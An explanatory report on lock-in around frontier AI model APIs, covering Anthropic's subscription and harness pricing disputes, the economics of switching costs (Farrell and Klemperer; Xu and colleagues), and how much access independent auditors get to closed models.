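# Vendor lock-in around frontier model APIs and independent auditors' access to models

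## How frontier models are sold and who audits them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what such models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. Few companies can afford to train one. Most companies that train one keep it on computers they control and sell access to it over the internet. These companies are providers. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost 90% of a $37 billion business market at the end of 2025.

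Two groups depend on the access these companies grant. Customers build products and working habits around a model and its tools, and may later find it too expensive to switch, even to something better or cheaper. Auditors are people or organisations, independent of the provider, that test its models or check its safety claims, and both tasks require access to the model. Both groups deal with the same few companies, but what keeps customers from switching may not be what limits auditors' access.

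### Two ways of buying a model

A business that wants to use a model in its own software buys access through the provider's API, which lets the software send requests to the model and get replies. The provider charges by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. A token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to *Pricing*, Anthropic's developer documentation. The published rate per token is called the list price, and it is higher for text the model writes (output) than for text it reads (input). Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for a model released in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50 for a September 2026 model.

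Anthropic charges by usage, and its own worked example prices an hour-long coding session by an agent using the older model Opus 5. The agent reads 50,000 tokens at $5 per million, costing 25 cents, and writes 15,000 at $25 per million, costing 37.5 cents. Running the agent on Anthropic's servers adds 8 cents for the hour, bringing the total to 70.5 cents. The total drops to 52.5 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens repeat text that Anthropic has stored from an earlier request, which is called caching. At Fable 5.2's list price, the tokens alone would cost a dollar without caching. These sums are small, but the bill grows with every request and has no ceiling, though large customers can negotiate volume discounts.

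People who want to use the model themselves usually take a flat-rate subscription instead. Anthropic charges $20 a month for its Pro plan in the United States, and its *What is the Max plan?* lists the next plan up at $100 a month for five times the usage. Subscribers pay nothing per token, but Anthropic limits their usage over every five hours and every week, with a separate weekly limit for Fable models. It states the limits as multiples of the Pro plan's allowance and says that how fast a subscriber reaches them depends on the model, the length of the chats and the size of the files. Subscribers therefore cannot tell in advance what a token costs them, which makes subscriptions hard to compare with paying per token.

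The monthly fee also pays for tools. Paid Claude plans include Claude Code, which writes and edits software on the user's instructions, and OpenAI includes its own coding agent, Codex, in its ChatGPT plans, even the free one. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed access to Codex through either a ChatGPT plan or an API key, so the same work could have two prices depending on how the user signed in.

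### A firm that builds on one provider

A firm of forty engineers that makes scheduling software for medical clinics might buy from Anthropic both for its product and for its staff. The product includes an assistant that reads patients' messages and proposes appointments. The assistant sends each message to Claude through the API. The engineers write the product's code with Claude Code, which they get through a subscription.

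Claude Code is a complement to the model, meaning a product that is more valuable when the two are used together. A hosted memory store, which keeps what an agent has learned from one session to the next, is another. Claude Code is also a harness, the software that lets a model act as well as answer. When an engineer asks for a bug fix, the harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a call to read a certain file, and the harness opens the file and sends back the contents. This repeats until the work is finished or a limit stops it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "harness" for this loop and calls the instructions and tool descriptions around it the scaffolding. In looser use, either word means the whole system.

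Suppose a rival now offers a model that would do the assistant's work just as well for less. Besides redirecting its software's requests, the firm would have to reword the assistant's instructions, which its engineers wrote to suit Claude, and test the results on a few thousand old messages before trusting the new model with patients. If the firm also changes coding agents, the engineers lose their saved settings and work more slowly for some weeks. These are switching costs, meaning what a customer must spend or give up to move, beyond the new provider's price.

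In a hypothetical example, a firm pays Anthropic $20,000 a month and could pay a rival $17,000, saving $36,000 a year, but moving would cost $50,000. If the firm looks only one year ahead, it stays and keeps paying the higher price. This is lock-in, where a customer stays with a worse or more expensive product because switching costs exceed the gain from moving. If the firm looks two years ahead, the saving is $72,000 and it should move. The strength of lock-in therefore depends partly on how long the customer expects the saving to last, which is hard to predict in this market. For example, Anthropic cut the list price by a fifth when it replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2.

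The firm could also use several providers' models at the same time, which is called multihoming. For instance, it could send routine messages to a cheap model and difficult ones to Claude, or let engineers keep both Claude Code and Codex. This takes work to maintain, since every set of instructions needs testing on every model, but a firm that already runs two models can shift work between them at short notice. In March 2026, Brookings gave similar reasons for being fairly unconcerned about the difficulty of switching: customers will move if the advantage is large enough or if a provider cuts them off, and developers can choose among several models of similar ability, including cheap open ones from China. This argument is about what customers could do and doesn't show how many actually switch.

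### How auditors get in

Most auditors open an account, pay the list price and send the model test questions, as any customer could. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few had earlier or deeper access. Public access lets auditors begin without anyone's permission. It also lets them study the model as the public uses it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests do not bring out.

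An auditor who gets access this way tests a finished product after its release, with its safeguards on. In most Claude applications, for example, when a question to Fable 5.2 triggers the safeguards, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 if it is about cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if it is about biology. API customers have to set up such a fallback themselves. An auditor who wanted to know how much Fable 5.2 could help someone make a pathogen would therefore be measuring the safeguards or an older model. Brundage and colleagues list more ordinary obstacles: very low rate limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and providers that switch to a weaker version of a model under heavy load without telling anyone.

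A handful of organisations get special access under a contract with the provider, including the research groups METR and Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The contract may let them test a model before release, or use a version trained not to refuse requests, but they seldom get much time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests until recently often covered only the final checkpoint, the last saved copy of the model before launch. Apollo objects that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the provider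 is already using the model internally. Apollo has an interest here because it hopes to do deeper testing itself, but its point about timing still holds.

That deeper work is the job of an embedded evaluator, an external auditor who works within the provider and has access to its internal systems, records and staff. The arrangement is new at this scale. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that placing auditors among the staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe a spectrum from a small group of embedded evaluators with extensive access to a large group of auditors who work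 outside the provider, with more independence but less access.

Auditors who get access by the same route may still see different amounts of the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. The clinic-software firm also has black-box access, which is all it needs. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while working on a request. Charnock and colleagues also include the ability to retrain the model on chosen examples. Partial access to the internals is called grey-box access, but sources differ on where it begins. Charnock and colleagues allow that a black-box tester may sometimes read the model's written reasoning, which Brundage and colleagues class as grey-box access.

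An auditor with a contract and a pre-release model may still have only black-box access. Anyone can have white-box access to models with published weights, such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, so the dispute over access is about models whose makers don't publish the weights.

### Two questions about one company's hold

Whether tool pricing locks in the clinic-software firm depends on how much cheaper Claude Code is with a subscription than at list price, what else the firm would lose by leaving, and whether similar firms actually leave. It makes sense to ask whether the same mechanism or a different one limits auditors only after answering those questions.

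The mechanism may not carry over to auditors unchanged, because switching costs matter only to those who can switch. The firm can take its business to OpenAI, but an auditor who wants to know whether Claude will deceive its users cannot find out by testing GPT-6, however cheap the tokens. A higher switching cost therefore makes no difference to the auditor. Tool prices might still affect auditors in another way, for example if a realistic test had to run inside the provider's own coding agent.

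A provider could limit auditors through high prices, by withholding what it does not sell, such as model weights, or through contract terms, such as confidentiality requirements. These obstacles can look alike from outside because each results in no audit. Lower API prices would not give an auditor access to the weights, and an auditor who had both could still be bound by a confidentiality agreement, so each obstacle needs a separate test.

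Price is the obstacle to an audit if a bigger budget would remove it, as it sometimes would. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to internals when the auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to internals was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to a different question as its answer to the auditor's. The audited models in both exercises were small classifiers, not frontier systems, so the result shows only that money can substitute for access in some audits but not in others.

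No provider lists a price for the weights of a closed model or a checkpoint from the middle of its training, so the pricing of tools cannot be what keeps auditors from getting them. A few kinds of access are neither openly sold nor entirely withheld. For example, Anthropic lets security teams and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards on some models. Approval depends on the applicant's credentials and does not appear to depend on a fee.

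An auditor who has access to a model and can afford to run it may still not be free to finish the work and publish the result. Contracts can stop the work. Anthropic's commercial terms, which Brookings quotes, forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. In August 2025 the company cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI is a rival, not an independent auditor, but the episode shows that a provider can end a paying customer's tests without raising the price. When auditors have special access, Brundage and colleagues observe, developers can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone gets to read it.

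## How the price of a tool raises the cost of leaving a model

Long before language models, sellers won customers with a low price and raised it later. Economists began to model the practice in earnest in the 1980s, and Paul Klemperer wrote several of the early papers. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) starts with two identical sellers and one customer who buys once in each of two periods. After the first purchase, switching sellers costs the customer a fixed sum. Neither seller can promise in the first period what it will charge in the second.

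Suppose a customer buys twice, each purchase costs the seller $100 to supply, and switching sellers costs the customer $30. For the second purchase, a rival would charge as little as $100, but switching would bring the customer's total to $130. The first seller can therefore charge just under $130. Both sellers know this beforehand, so they compete for the first sale until its price falls to $70. The customer pays about $200 for the two purchases, the same as if there were no switching cost.

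This customer is locked in but no worse off, because the initial discount offsets the later overcharge. Farrell and Klemperer therefore warn against concluding from lock-in alone that there is a competition problem, or from an initial price below cost that the seller is trying to destroy rivals.

Farrell and Klemperer also think customers usually do worse in real markets. Customers who can choose how much to buy will buy too much at $70 and too little at $130. Sellers may spend their expected profit on marketing instead of a discount, leaving customers with only the overcharge. A seller who charges old and new customers the same price, as a provider does with a published list price, must also choose between a low price that attracts new customers and a high one that earns more from those who won't leave. The more customers it already has, the more it gains from the high price. On balance,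 Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices, though prices fall in some of the models they describe.

### When it pays to stay

A customer comparing two equally good models should stay if

saving per month × number of months the saving lasts < cost of moving.

The firm that could save $3,000 a month by spending $50,000 to switch would break even after about 17 months. The same inequality gives the most a provider can overcharge, which is about $2,080 a month if switching costs $50,000 and the firm looks two years ahead. If the rival's model is also better, the firm should add the value of the improvement to the saving.

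Farrell and Klemperer count new equipment, setting up a relationship and learning to use a product among the costs of moving. Habit may count too. Shum, whose 1999 study of breakfast cereal they cite, put the average cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. (They add that studies of this kind treat shoppers as giving no thought to later purchases.)

A discount that the customer forfeits by leaving, as with an airline's frequent-flyer programme, is also a switching cost. Retraining engineers uses up working hours that nobody gets back, whereas a forfeited discount is money that the seller keeps. A firm also retrains its engineers only once, so that cost matters less over a longer planning period. It forfeits a monthly discount every month, so planning further ahead doesn't make that loss matter less.

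### A discount that applies in only one harness

Suppose a programmer pays $200 a month for a plan that covers $3,000 of usage at list price, as long as all of it goes through the provider's own harness. These figures are invented, and real plans have more complicated terms.

A programmer who prefers another company's harness can use the same model through the API, but only at list price. The same month's work then costs $3,000, so changing harness while keeping the model costs $2,800 more a month. This is the most the programmer can lose, because someone paying by the token would probably use fewer tokens and give up the least useful work first.

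None of that $2,800 is a cost of changing *model*. If a rival provider sells a similar plan for $200, the programmer can switch to its model and harness together and pay the same as before. So on the first day of the subscription, leaving both is almost free, even though leaving only the harness is very expensive.

Over the following year the programmer writes standing instructions for the agent, connects it to the company's test system, decides what it may do without asking and gets used to its commands. Suppose redoing all this in another harness would take $5,000 worth of time, and rewording the instructions for a different model another $1,000. With an independent harness that works with any model, switching to a rival's model would cost only the $1,000. The provider's harness runs only the provider's models, so the programmer would have to replace it too, and switching would cost $6,000.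 If the rival's model saved the programmer $100 a month, it would take ten months to recover $1,000 and five years to recover $6,000.

The programmer could have avoided this by choosing the independent harness at the start, but two months at list price would have cost more than the $5,000 that choice would eventually save. The plan is therefore the sensible choice even for someone who expects the lock-in.

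The size of the discount is a poor measure of how locked in the programmer is. Spread over one year, $6,000 of switching costs comes to $500 a month, so the provider could raise the plan's monthly price from $200 to about $700 before the programmer left for the rival's plan. It could charge close to $3,000 only if rivals also stopped selling such plans, because the programmer's alternative would then be paying list price. Competition among several providers offering similar discounts protects the programmer.

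The companies that make independent harnesses have no such protection. Their users pay list price for the model, so to win the programmer, one of these companies would need a product worth $2,800 a month more than the provider's. Farrell and Klemperer discuss several theories in which a company that sells one product cannot enter a market where the incumbent ties two together. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, worried more generally that companies with the most capable models would extend their market power to the products built on them. They wrote before plans of this kind were common, so this was a prediction rather than evidence about coding agents. If it came true here, the customers of independent harnesses would also lose, because those harnesses make it easy to change models.

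Farrell and Klemperer cite an account of how Gillette and its competitors, who made their profit on blades, tried to make blades that fitted one another's razors and razors that took only their own blades. A provider does much the same when it sells its model for use in any harness but builds a harness that runs only its own model.

### Lock-in through experience

So far the cost of rebuilding has been a made-up number. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) derives it from how much the customer has used the model. The paper's theory has two periods. In the first, only one provider, the incumbent, sells a model. A customer adapts the model to its own product, as the clinic-software firm did when its engineers wrote and tested the assistant's instructions. In the second, a rival arrives with an equally capable model, and the customer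 chooses between the two.

In the first period, the incumbent sets its fee per unit of use, w₁, and its openness, η₁. Openness is a single number for everything the incumbent makes available that makes the model easier to adapt: documentation, tools, stable interfaces, rights to modify, and perhaps the weights. A provider that sells only through an API can still be more or less open in this sense.

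The customer earns θ for each unit of use and keeps θ − w₁ after paying the fee. It chooses how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the model. Xu and colleagues scale the numbers so that Q₁ is also the amount of use, because users spend more time with a better product. The work costs the customer

c·Q₁² ÷ (1 + η₁),

where c sets the general level of adaptation costs. The customer's most profitable choice is Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) ÷ 2c, so a lower fee or more openness leads to more use.

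In the second period the cost of adaptation depends on whose model the customer picks. With the incumbent it is

c·Q₂² ÷ [(1 + k·Q₁)(1 + η₂)],

and with the rival it is

c·Q₂² ÷ [(1 + η₁)(1 + η_R)],

where η₂ and η_R are the two providers' openness in that period. The number k measures how much each unit of earlier use has taught the customer about this particular model. A customer who leaves loses that advantage. But the incumbent's earlier openness, η₁, helps the customer adapt the *rival's* model, because published tools and documentation are often useful for more than one model.

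With no third period to worry about, both providers open up fully and charge the low fee. Those terms cancel, and the customer stays if

k·Q₁ ≥ η₁.

The customer stays if what it has learned about the incumbent's model is worth at least as much as the help the incumbent has given to anyone wanting to leave. More openness increases that help, but it also increases use, so the customer learns more. In the range that Xu and colleagues study, the help grows faster than the value of what the customer learns. For each fee, there is therefore a limit on how open the incumbent can be without losing the customer.

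The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. Under *Harvest*, it charges the high fee, opens up fully, and lets the customer leave in the second period. Under *Defend*, it charges the high fee but opens up only as far as it can without losing the customer. Under *Dominate*, it charges the low fee so that the customer uses the model more and learns more, which lets the incumbent open up further and still keep the customer.

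Xu and colleagues plot a case with θ = 10, c = 0.5, k = 0.03, a high fee of 2, a low fee of 0.8 and maximum openness of 0.55. Under the high fee the customer keeps 8 per unit. Multiplying by k gives 0.24, and the limit on openness is 0.24 ÷ (1 − 0.24), or about 0.32. Under the low fee the customer keeps 9.2, and the same steps give about 0.38. The rest follows from the formulas:

| Strategy | First fee | Openness | Use, period one | Revenue, period one | Revenue, period two | Total |
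|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2 | 0.55 | 12.4 | 24.8 | 0 | 24.8 |
| Defend | 2 | 0.32 | 10.5 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 36.1 |
| Dominate | 0.8 | 0.38 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 25.9 |

(Rounding explains why the last row is a tenth out. The provider has no costs in this theory, so revenue is profit.)

Both strategies keep the customer, but Defend is much better for the incumbent. Under Defend, the incumbent holds back documentation and tools. It loses 3.7 in the first period because the customer uses the model less, but gains 15 in the second. Under Dominate, the incumbent cuts its fee, losing almost 11 in the first period and gaining less than 1 in the second.

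Under Defend, the customer pays the high fee first and the low fee later, the reverse of the order in Farrell and Klemperer. Nobody competes for the customer at the start, so the incumbent offers no introductory discount, and once a competitor arrives, the incumbent has to match its price. The incumbent still profits from lock-in, because without it the customer would go to the rival. Only Dominate resembles the familiar tactic of charging a low price at first to build a customer base, and even then the price doesn't rise later.

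The most profitable strategy depends on k. In a second case, with θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5 and maximum openness of 1.5, the incumbent Harvests while k is below 0.192, because keeping the customer would cost too much. Just above 0.192 it switches to Defend, and openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.32. Openness rises slowly to 0.42 as k increases, then jumps to 1.14 at k = 0.237, where the incumbent cuts its fee and starts to Dominate. As customers learn more from using its model, a provider may therefore become less open at first and then more open again.

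### When compulsory openness backfires

If restricted openness keeps the customer from leaving, an obvious remedy is to require full openness, and under Defend this works. In the table's example, the requirement turns Defend into Harvest. The fee stays at 2, and the customer uses the model more in the first period, then moves to a rival that is easier to adapt. Total welfare (both providers' profits, the customer's profit and the benefit to users) rises from about 396 to 515, and only the incumbent is worse off.

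Dominate is different because the incumbent charges a low fee in the first period, giving up revenue to gain a customer who will stay for the second. Under full openness the customer will leave anyway, so the incumbent charges the high fee while it can. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the damage in the first period exceeds the benefit in the second.

In their second case, k = 0.26. Without a full-openness requirement, the incumbent charges a fee of 0.5 and sets openness at about 1.41, close to the maximum of 1.5. The requirement therefore adds little openness, but it raises the fee to 2.5. In the first period, use falls from 5.4 to 3.1 and welfare falls by 13. In the second period, the customer moves to the rival's model, which is now slightly easier to adapt, and welfare rises by 8.4. The net welfare loss is about 4.6 out of 159, or 3%.

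At these parameters, the trap also exists only for a narrow range of k, from about 0.257 to 0.267, the highest value the theory covers. For lower values, the requirement either changes nothing or makes people better off overall.

Xu and colleagues test several changes to their assumptions, and most of them shrink or remove the trap. The most important change lets the customer apply some of what it has learned from the incumbent's model to the rival's. In the basic version, none of that learning carries over. If a little of it does, the incumbent finds the customer harder to keep and has less reason to charge the low fee. With the other numbers unchanged, the trap disappears once the coefficient for learning that carries over reaches about 0.005, less than a fiftieth of the k at which the trap occurs. An engineer who has spent a year writing instructions for one model has surely learned something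 about writing them for another, so the basic version looks like an extreme case.

At the same parameters, the trap also disappears unless published material is more than two thirds as useful for adapting a rival's model as it is in the basic version. Ordinary running costs can reverse the requirement's effect on welfare. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25 and k = 0.26, the requirement lowers welfare if the customer has no other costs, but raises it if each unit of use also costs the customer 0.25 in computing or data, a twentieth of what that unit earns. If the rival has to pay to enter the market, the requirement can waste that money, but it can also bring in a rival that the incumbent would otherwise have kept out.

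A small public subsidy for using models can fail in a similar way. With a low fee of 0.8 and a subsidy of 0.5 per unit, the incumbent switches from Dominate to Defend in a narrow range of k, from about 0.180 to 0.187. It raises the fee to 2.5, so the customer pays 2 after the subsidy, up from 0.8, and it also becomes less open. These results are best read as a reason to ask how a provider will change its prices in response to a rule, not as a forecast that openness rules will do harm, and Xu and colleagues don't present them as one.

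### What the theory leaves out

The theory has one customer, one rival and two possible fees, both set by assumption. A provider free to choose any fee might respond to an openness rule with a smaller increase. The customer also considers only the current period's profit when deciding how much to adapt the model. A customer who planned further ahead might use the incumbent's model less, or keep a second one in use, to avoid dependence. Xu and colleagues leave both points to future work.

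They also assume that the two models are equally capable. As support, they cite models with published weights, such as Kimi K3, which came close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined index at its release in July 2026. They acknowledge that results varied by task and that the strongest closed models kept some advantages. If one model is much better for the customer's purpose, that difference could easily outweigh k.

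Nobody knows how large k is for any real product. Xu and colleagues propose measuring it by giving comparable teams different amounts of experience with one model, then having them adapt either that model or a rival's to a new task at a fixed level of quality. If experienced teams spent $8,000 where beginners spent $10,000, experience would have made them 25% more efficient. Repeating the comparison on the rival's model would show how much of that gain they keep when they switch. Observing low fees and loyal customers can't replace this experiment, because a better model or better marketing would produce the same pattern.

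Xu and colleagues' theory doesn't include harnesses, and the incumbent in it charges the same fee per unit whatever software the customer uses. A cheap plan could still have the same effect as the low fee under Dominate, since it encourages use and use builds experience. But the formulas don't include the $2,800 penalty for changing harness, so they can't be used to calculate how large that penalty needs to be to keep a customer.

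The theory doesn't include an auditor either, but it suggests a distinction that matters for audits. The incumbent restricts openness because published material helps customers leave, and Xu and colleagues note that showing something to a regulator in confidence need not help a rival in the same way. By that reasoning, a provider could let an auditor inspect its weights privately without making it easier for customers to leave, as long as nothing leaked. The provider would then have no reason to refuse in order to keep customers, though it may have other reasons.

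### Other reasons to sell the two together

A provider might offer a discount in its own harness for reasons unrelated to lock-in, such as lower costs. It can design the harness to send requests that are cheap to process, for instance by caching heavily, which cut the bill by about a quarter in Anthropic's coding example. The invented plan is 93% below list price, so savings on that scale would explain only a small part of the discount. A well-designed independent harness could also use caching. An outsider would need internal cost data from the provider to know how much cheaper the provider's harness is to serve.

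List price also differs from cost. Vipra and Korinek describe foundation models as very expensive to train and, by comparison, very cheap to run. A company with such costs can profit from selling extra usage well below list price to people who would never pay full price, as long as its business customers keep paying it. To do this, it has to keep those customers from buying at the lower price. If the $200 plan worked with any software, the clinic-software firm could run its patients' assistant on one. Requiring the provider's own harness prevents that. A rule against using the plan in products for other people would also prevent it, while leaving the programmer free to choose a harness.

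A better-established reason is that when separate companies make the model and the tool, each adds a profit margin. Suppose a coding tool costs nothing to run and would sell 100 subscriptions if it were free, and one fewer for every dollar on its monthly price. A company that owned both the model and the tool would charge $50, sell 50 subscriptions and earn $2,500. If the companies are separate, the provider earns the most by charging the tool's maker $50 per subscription. The maker then earns the most by charging customers $75, and sells only 25 subscriptions. Customers pay 50% more, and the two companies together earn only $1,875. Economists call this double marginalization, and a provider that makes its own tool avoids it.

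Xu and colleagues find the same benefit when the incumbent and its customer merge and the fee between them disappears. In their second case, the merged company does twice as much adaptation in the first period as it would under Harvest (6.25 against 3.125). But they assume it must keep using its own model in the second period, even if the rival's is easier to adapt. At k = 0.1, the loss from this restriction exceeds the gain from merging, and total welfare is 112, compared with 154 for separate companies. The merger raises welfare only if k is above about 0.18, where experience with the old model is worth more than the chance to switch. More of the benefit survives if the merged company can use the rival's model for some of its work. A provider could therefore own the tool, and so gain from removing a margin, without tying it to one model, which causes much of the harm.

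Customers may also prefer to have one supplier. Farrell and Klemperer point out that dealing with each additional seller takes time, which is a good reason for companies to sell several products. Loyalty discounts can also prevent wasteful switching. When sellers charge new customers less than existing ones, some customers go to the trouble of switching to a company whose costs are no lower, and a loyalty discount discourages them.

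These explanations and lock-in can all be true of the same plan, so looking for a single motive makes little sense. Farrell and Klemperer suggest looking closely at companies with market power that choose to make switching harder when compatibility would cost no more. For the $200 plan, the question is whether the programmer's work would cost the provider more to serve in another harness. If the cost is roughly the same, lower serving costs can't justify the extra $2,800.

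## Subscriptions that are cheaper inside the provider's own tools

Anthropic's subscriptions closely resemble the invented $200 plan that works in only one harness. When a subscriber signs in to Claude Code, the program receives a login token, a string of characters that it sends with each request so that Anthropic knows which plan to charge. According to the coding blog VibecodedThis, developers worked out in late 2025 how to copy this token into other companies' harnesses and use Claude there at the flat rate.

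OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, labelled its requests to look like Claude Code's. Anthropic began blocking such requests on 9 January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that outside harnesses caused faults that Anthropic could not diagnose and that users blamed on the model, VentureBeat reported. He also admitted that Anthropic's filters had banned some accounts by mistake. In February Anthropic added the rule to its documentation, barring subscribers from using their login tokens in any other product. After an outcry, the company said nothing was changing, according to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* from Engineer's Codex.

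### From a ban to a surcharge

The next dispute was over OpenClaw, an open-source harness that lets an agent run day and night and take instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February. Anthropic told subscribers in an email, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), that from 4 April their plan limits would no longer cover outside harnesses, "including OpenClaw". Subscribers could still run Claude in OpenClaw if they paid by the token, either with an API key or through "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go balance attached to the plan.

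Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription and up to 30% off prepaid usage. It also said it would extend the rule to all outside harnesses within weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Steinberger and an investor, Dave Morin, had asked for gentler terms and said they got a week's delay.

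The April rule had a gap because OpenClaw could stay on the flat rate by handing its work to `claude -p`, a Claude Code command that runs a task without a person at the keyboard. OpenClaw's documentation stated in late April that Anthropic's staff had approved this kind of use, according to claudefa.st (2026).

On 13 May Anthropic announced a plan that would have closed the gap. From 15 June, `claude -p`, outside apps and the Agent SDK (Anthropic's toolkit for building agents) would have drawn on a separate monthly credit instead of plan limits. The credit would have been $20 for Pro subscribers and $100 or $200 for the two Max plans, spent at API rates and lost if unused. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) called this an improvement on the April ban for OpenClaw users, but it was worse for anyone who had been using the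 gap. A subscriber on the $200 plan whose monthly work in an outside app came to $3,000 at list price would have used up the credit and owed another $2,800.

Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. It told The Decoder that it wanted to fit the plan better to the way people used Claude (*Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms*, 2026). The Decoder suspected other motives, because OpenAI was reportedly considering steep cuts to its API prices and Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, could not risk losing customers.

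On 7 October, Anthropic introduced a credit after all, without changing subscribers' plan limits. *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month for Max subscribers and $20 or $100 per seat for Team plans, up to $500 per team. Subscribers can spend the credit through the API and on agents they build with the Agent SDK, but not on ordinary Claude Code sessions.

### What a Claude plan pays for now

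Accounts from mid-2026 differ on whether use through outside harnesses counts toward a subscription plan's limits. Vaughan (2026), in *The Three Migration Paths into Codex CLI*, treated the switch to separate credits as settled, but he was writing on 11 June, four days before Anthropic paused it. Anthropic said in its notice of the pause that outside apps "still draw from your subscription limits". Yet three weeks later, Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, signed in to Pi, an independent harness, with his Claude plan and got a warning that Anthropic would bill him by the token.

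Both can be right, because "outside app" covers two kinds of software. Some apps are a new front end for Anthropic's own harness, run through the Agent SDK or `claude -p`. The May plan would have moved these apps off plan limits, but the pause kept them on those limits. Pi runs its own loop and only uses the login, and Anthropic had started charging for that kind of use in April. Anthropic has not stated this distinction, but it fits all of the notices.

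Anthropic's current rules are firmer than the June notice. *Log in to your Claude account* asks people who use outside tools to pay with an API key. Anthropic may let subscribers use certain tools with their plan login, but it reserves the right to charge that use at API rates, and it prohibits tools that try to route their traffic against plan limits. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* also bars developers from offering a Claude login in their own products, though another company may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code for subscribers to sign in to. The 7 October update in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says the Agent SDK and `claude -p` still draw on plan limits, and it no longer mentions outside apps.

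| How the subscriber runs Claude | What pays for it |
|---|---|
| Claude Code or the Claude apps | Plan limits |
| Agent SDK or `claude -p`, signed in with the plan | Plan limits |
| Unmodified Claude Code hosted in another company's product, signed in with the plan | Plan limits |
| An outside harness, signed in with the plan | Nothing guaranteed; if Anthropic allows it, it may charge API rates |
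| An outside harness with an API key | API rates, less any monthly API credit |

Subscribers therefore can't count on getting the flat rate in an outside harness. The October credit offsets this slightly, since a Max subscriber can apparently spend up to $200 of it in any harness that accepts an API key.

### How large the discount is

The day after the May announcement, Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, told its customers that Claude plans had given users of agents about 15 to 30 times as much use as the same money bought at API prices. On a $200 plan, that would mean $3,000 to $6,000 of use. Zed did not explain how it reached the figure. Zed also had a commercial interest, because its editor works with many providers' agents and the new credit would have made Claude more expensive there. Theo Browne, the developer behind another affected tool, estimated a 25-fold loss, also without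 showing his calculation.

The research firm SemiAnalysis measured the discount by buying one of each OpenAI and Anthropic plan, running long coding tasks until they hit the weekly limits, and pricing the tokens at API rates. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported the results in June. OpenAI's $200 ChatGPT Pro plan allowed up to $14,000 of use a month, or 70 times its price, and Anthropic's $200 Max plan allowed about $8,000, or 40 times its price. The usual rule of thumb had been $2,000, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*.

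These are maximums that only someone who exhausts the limits every week reaches. A Max subscriber who used a tenth of the allowance would have got $800 of use for $200, and one who used a fortieth would have got no discount. The flat rate also inflates such totals, because subscribers pay nothing extra for another hour of an agent's work.

The gap between the fee and the API price also doesn't measure Anthropic's loss. *The Subsidized AGI Economy* (Cuofano, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis assumed 75% of the API price is profit margin. If that is right, $8,000 of use at API prices costs Anthropic $2,000 to serve, and the $200 plan breaks even when the subscriber uses a tenth of the allowance.

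Later figures from SemiAnalysis allow a rough estimate of the average discount, which is more useful than a ceiling. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) estimated in October that subscriptions brought in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but could take up over 40% of the computing power it used to run its models. If the other 60% of computing power earned the other 90% of revenue, subscribers as a group paid about a sixth as much as everyone else for the same computing power. This average discount is still large, but far below 40 times.

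By October the June figures were out of date too. Megalaa and colleagues sent requests made up almost entirely of one type of token, such as output or cached input, and measured how far the provider's usage meter moved. They found that a plan's value depends heavily on the model and the kind of work, so no single multiple describes it. They also found that Claude plans had become worth more than five times as much as OpenAI's, which had been ahead in June. OpenAI had since halved the allowance on its $200 plan. Providers can also change how much of the allowance a token uses without announcing it.

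### Capacity, caching and Anthropic's own harness

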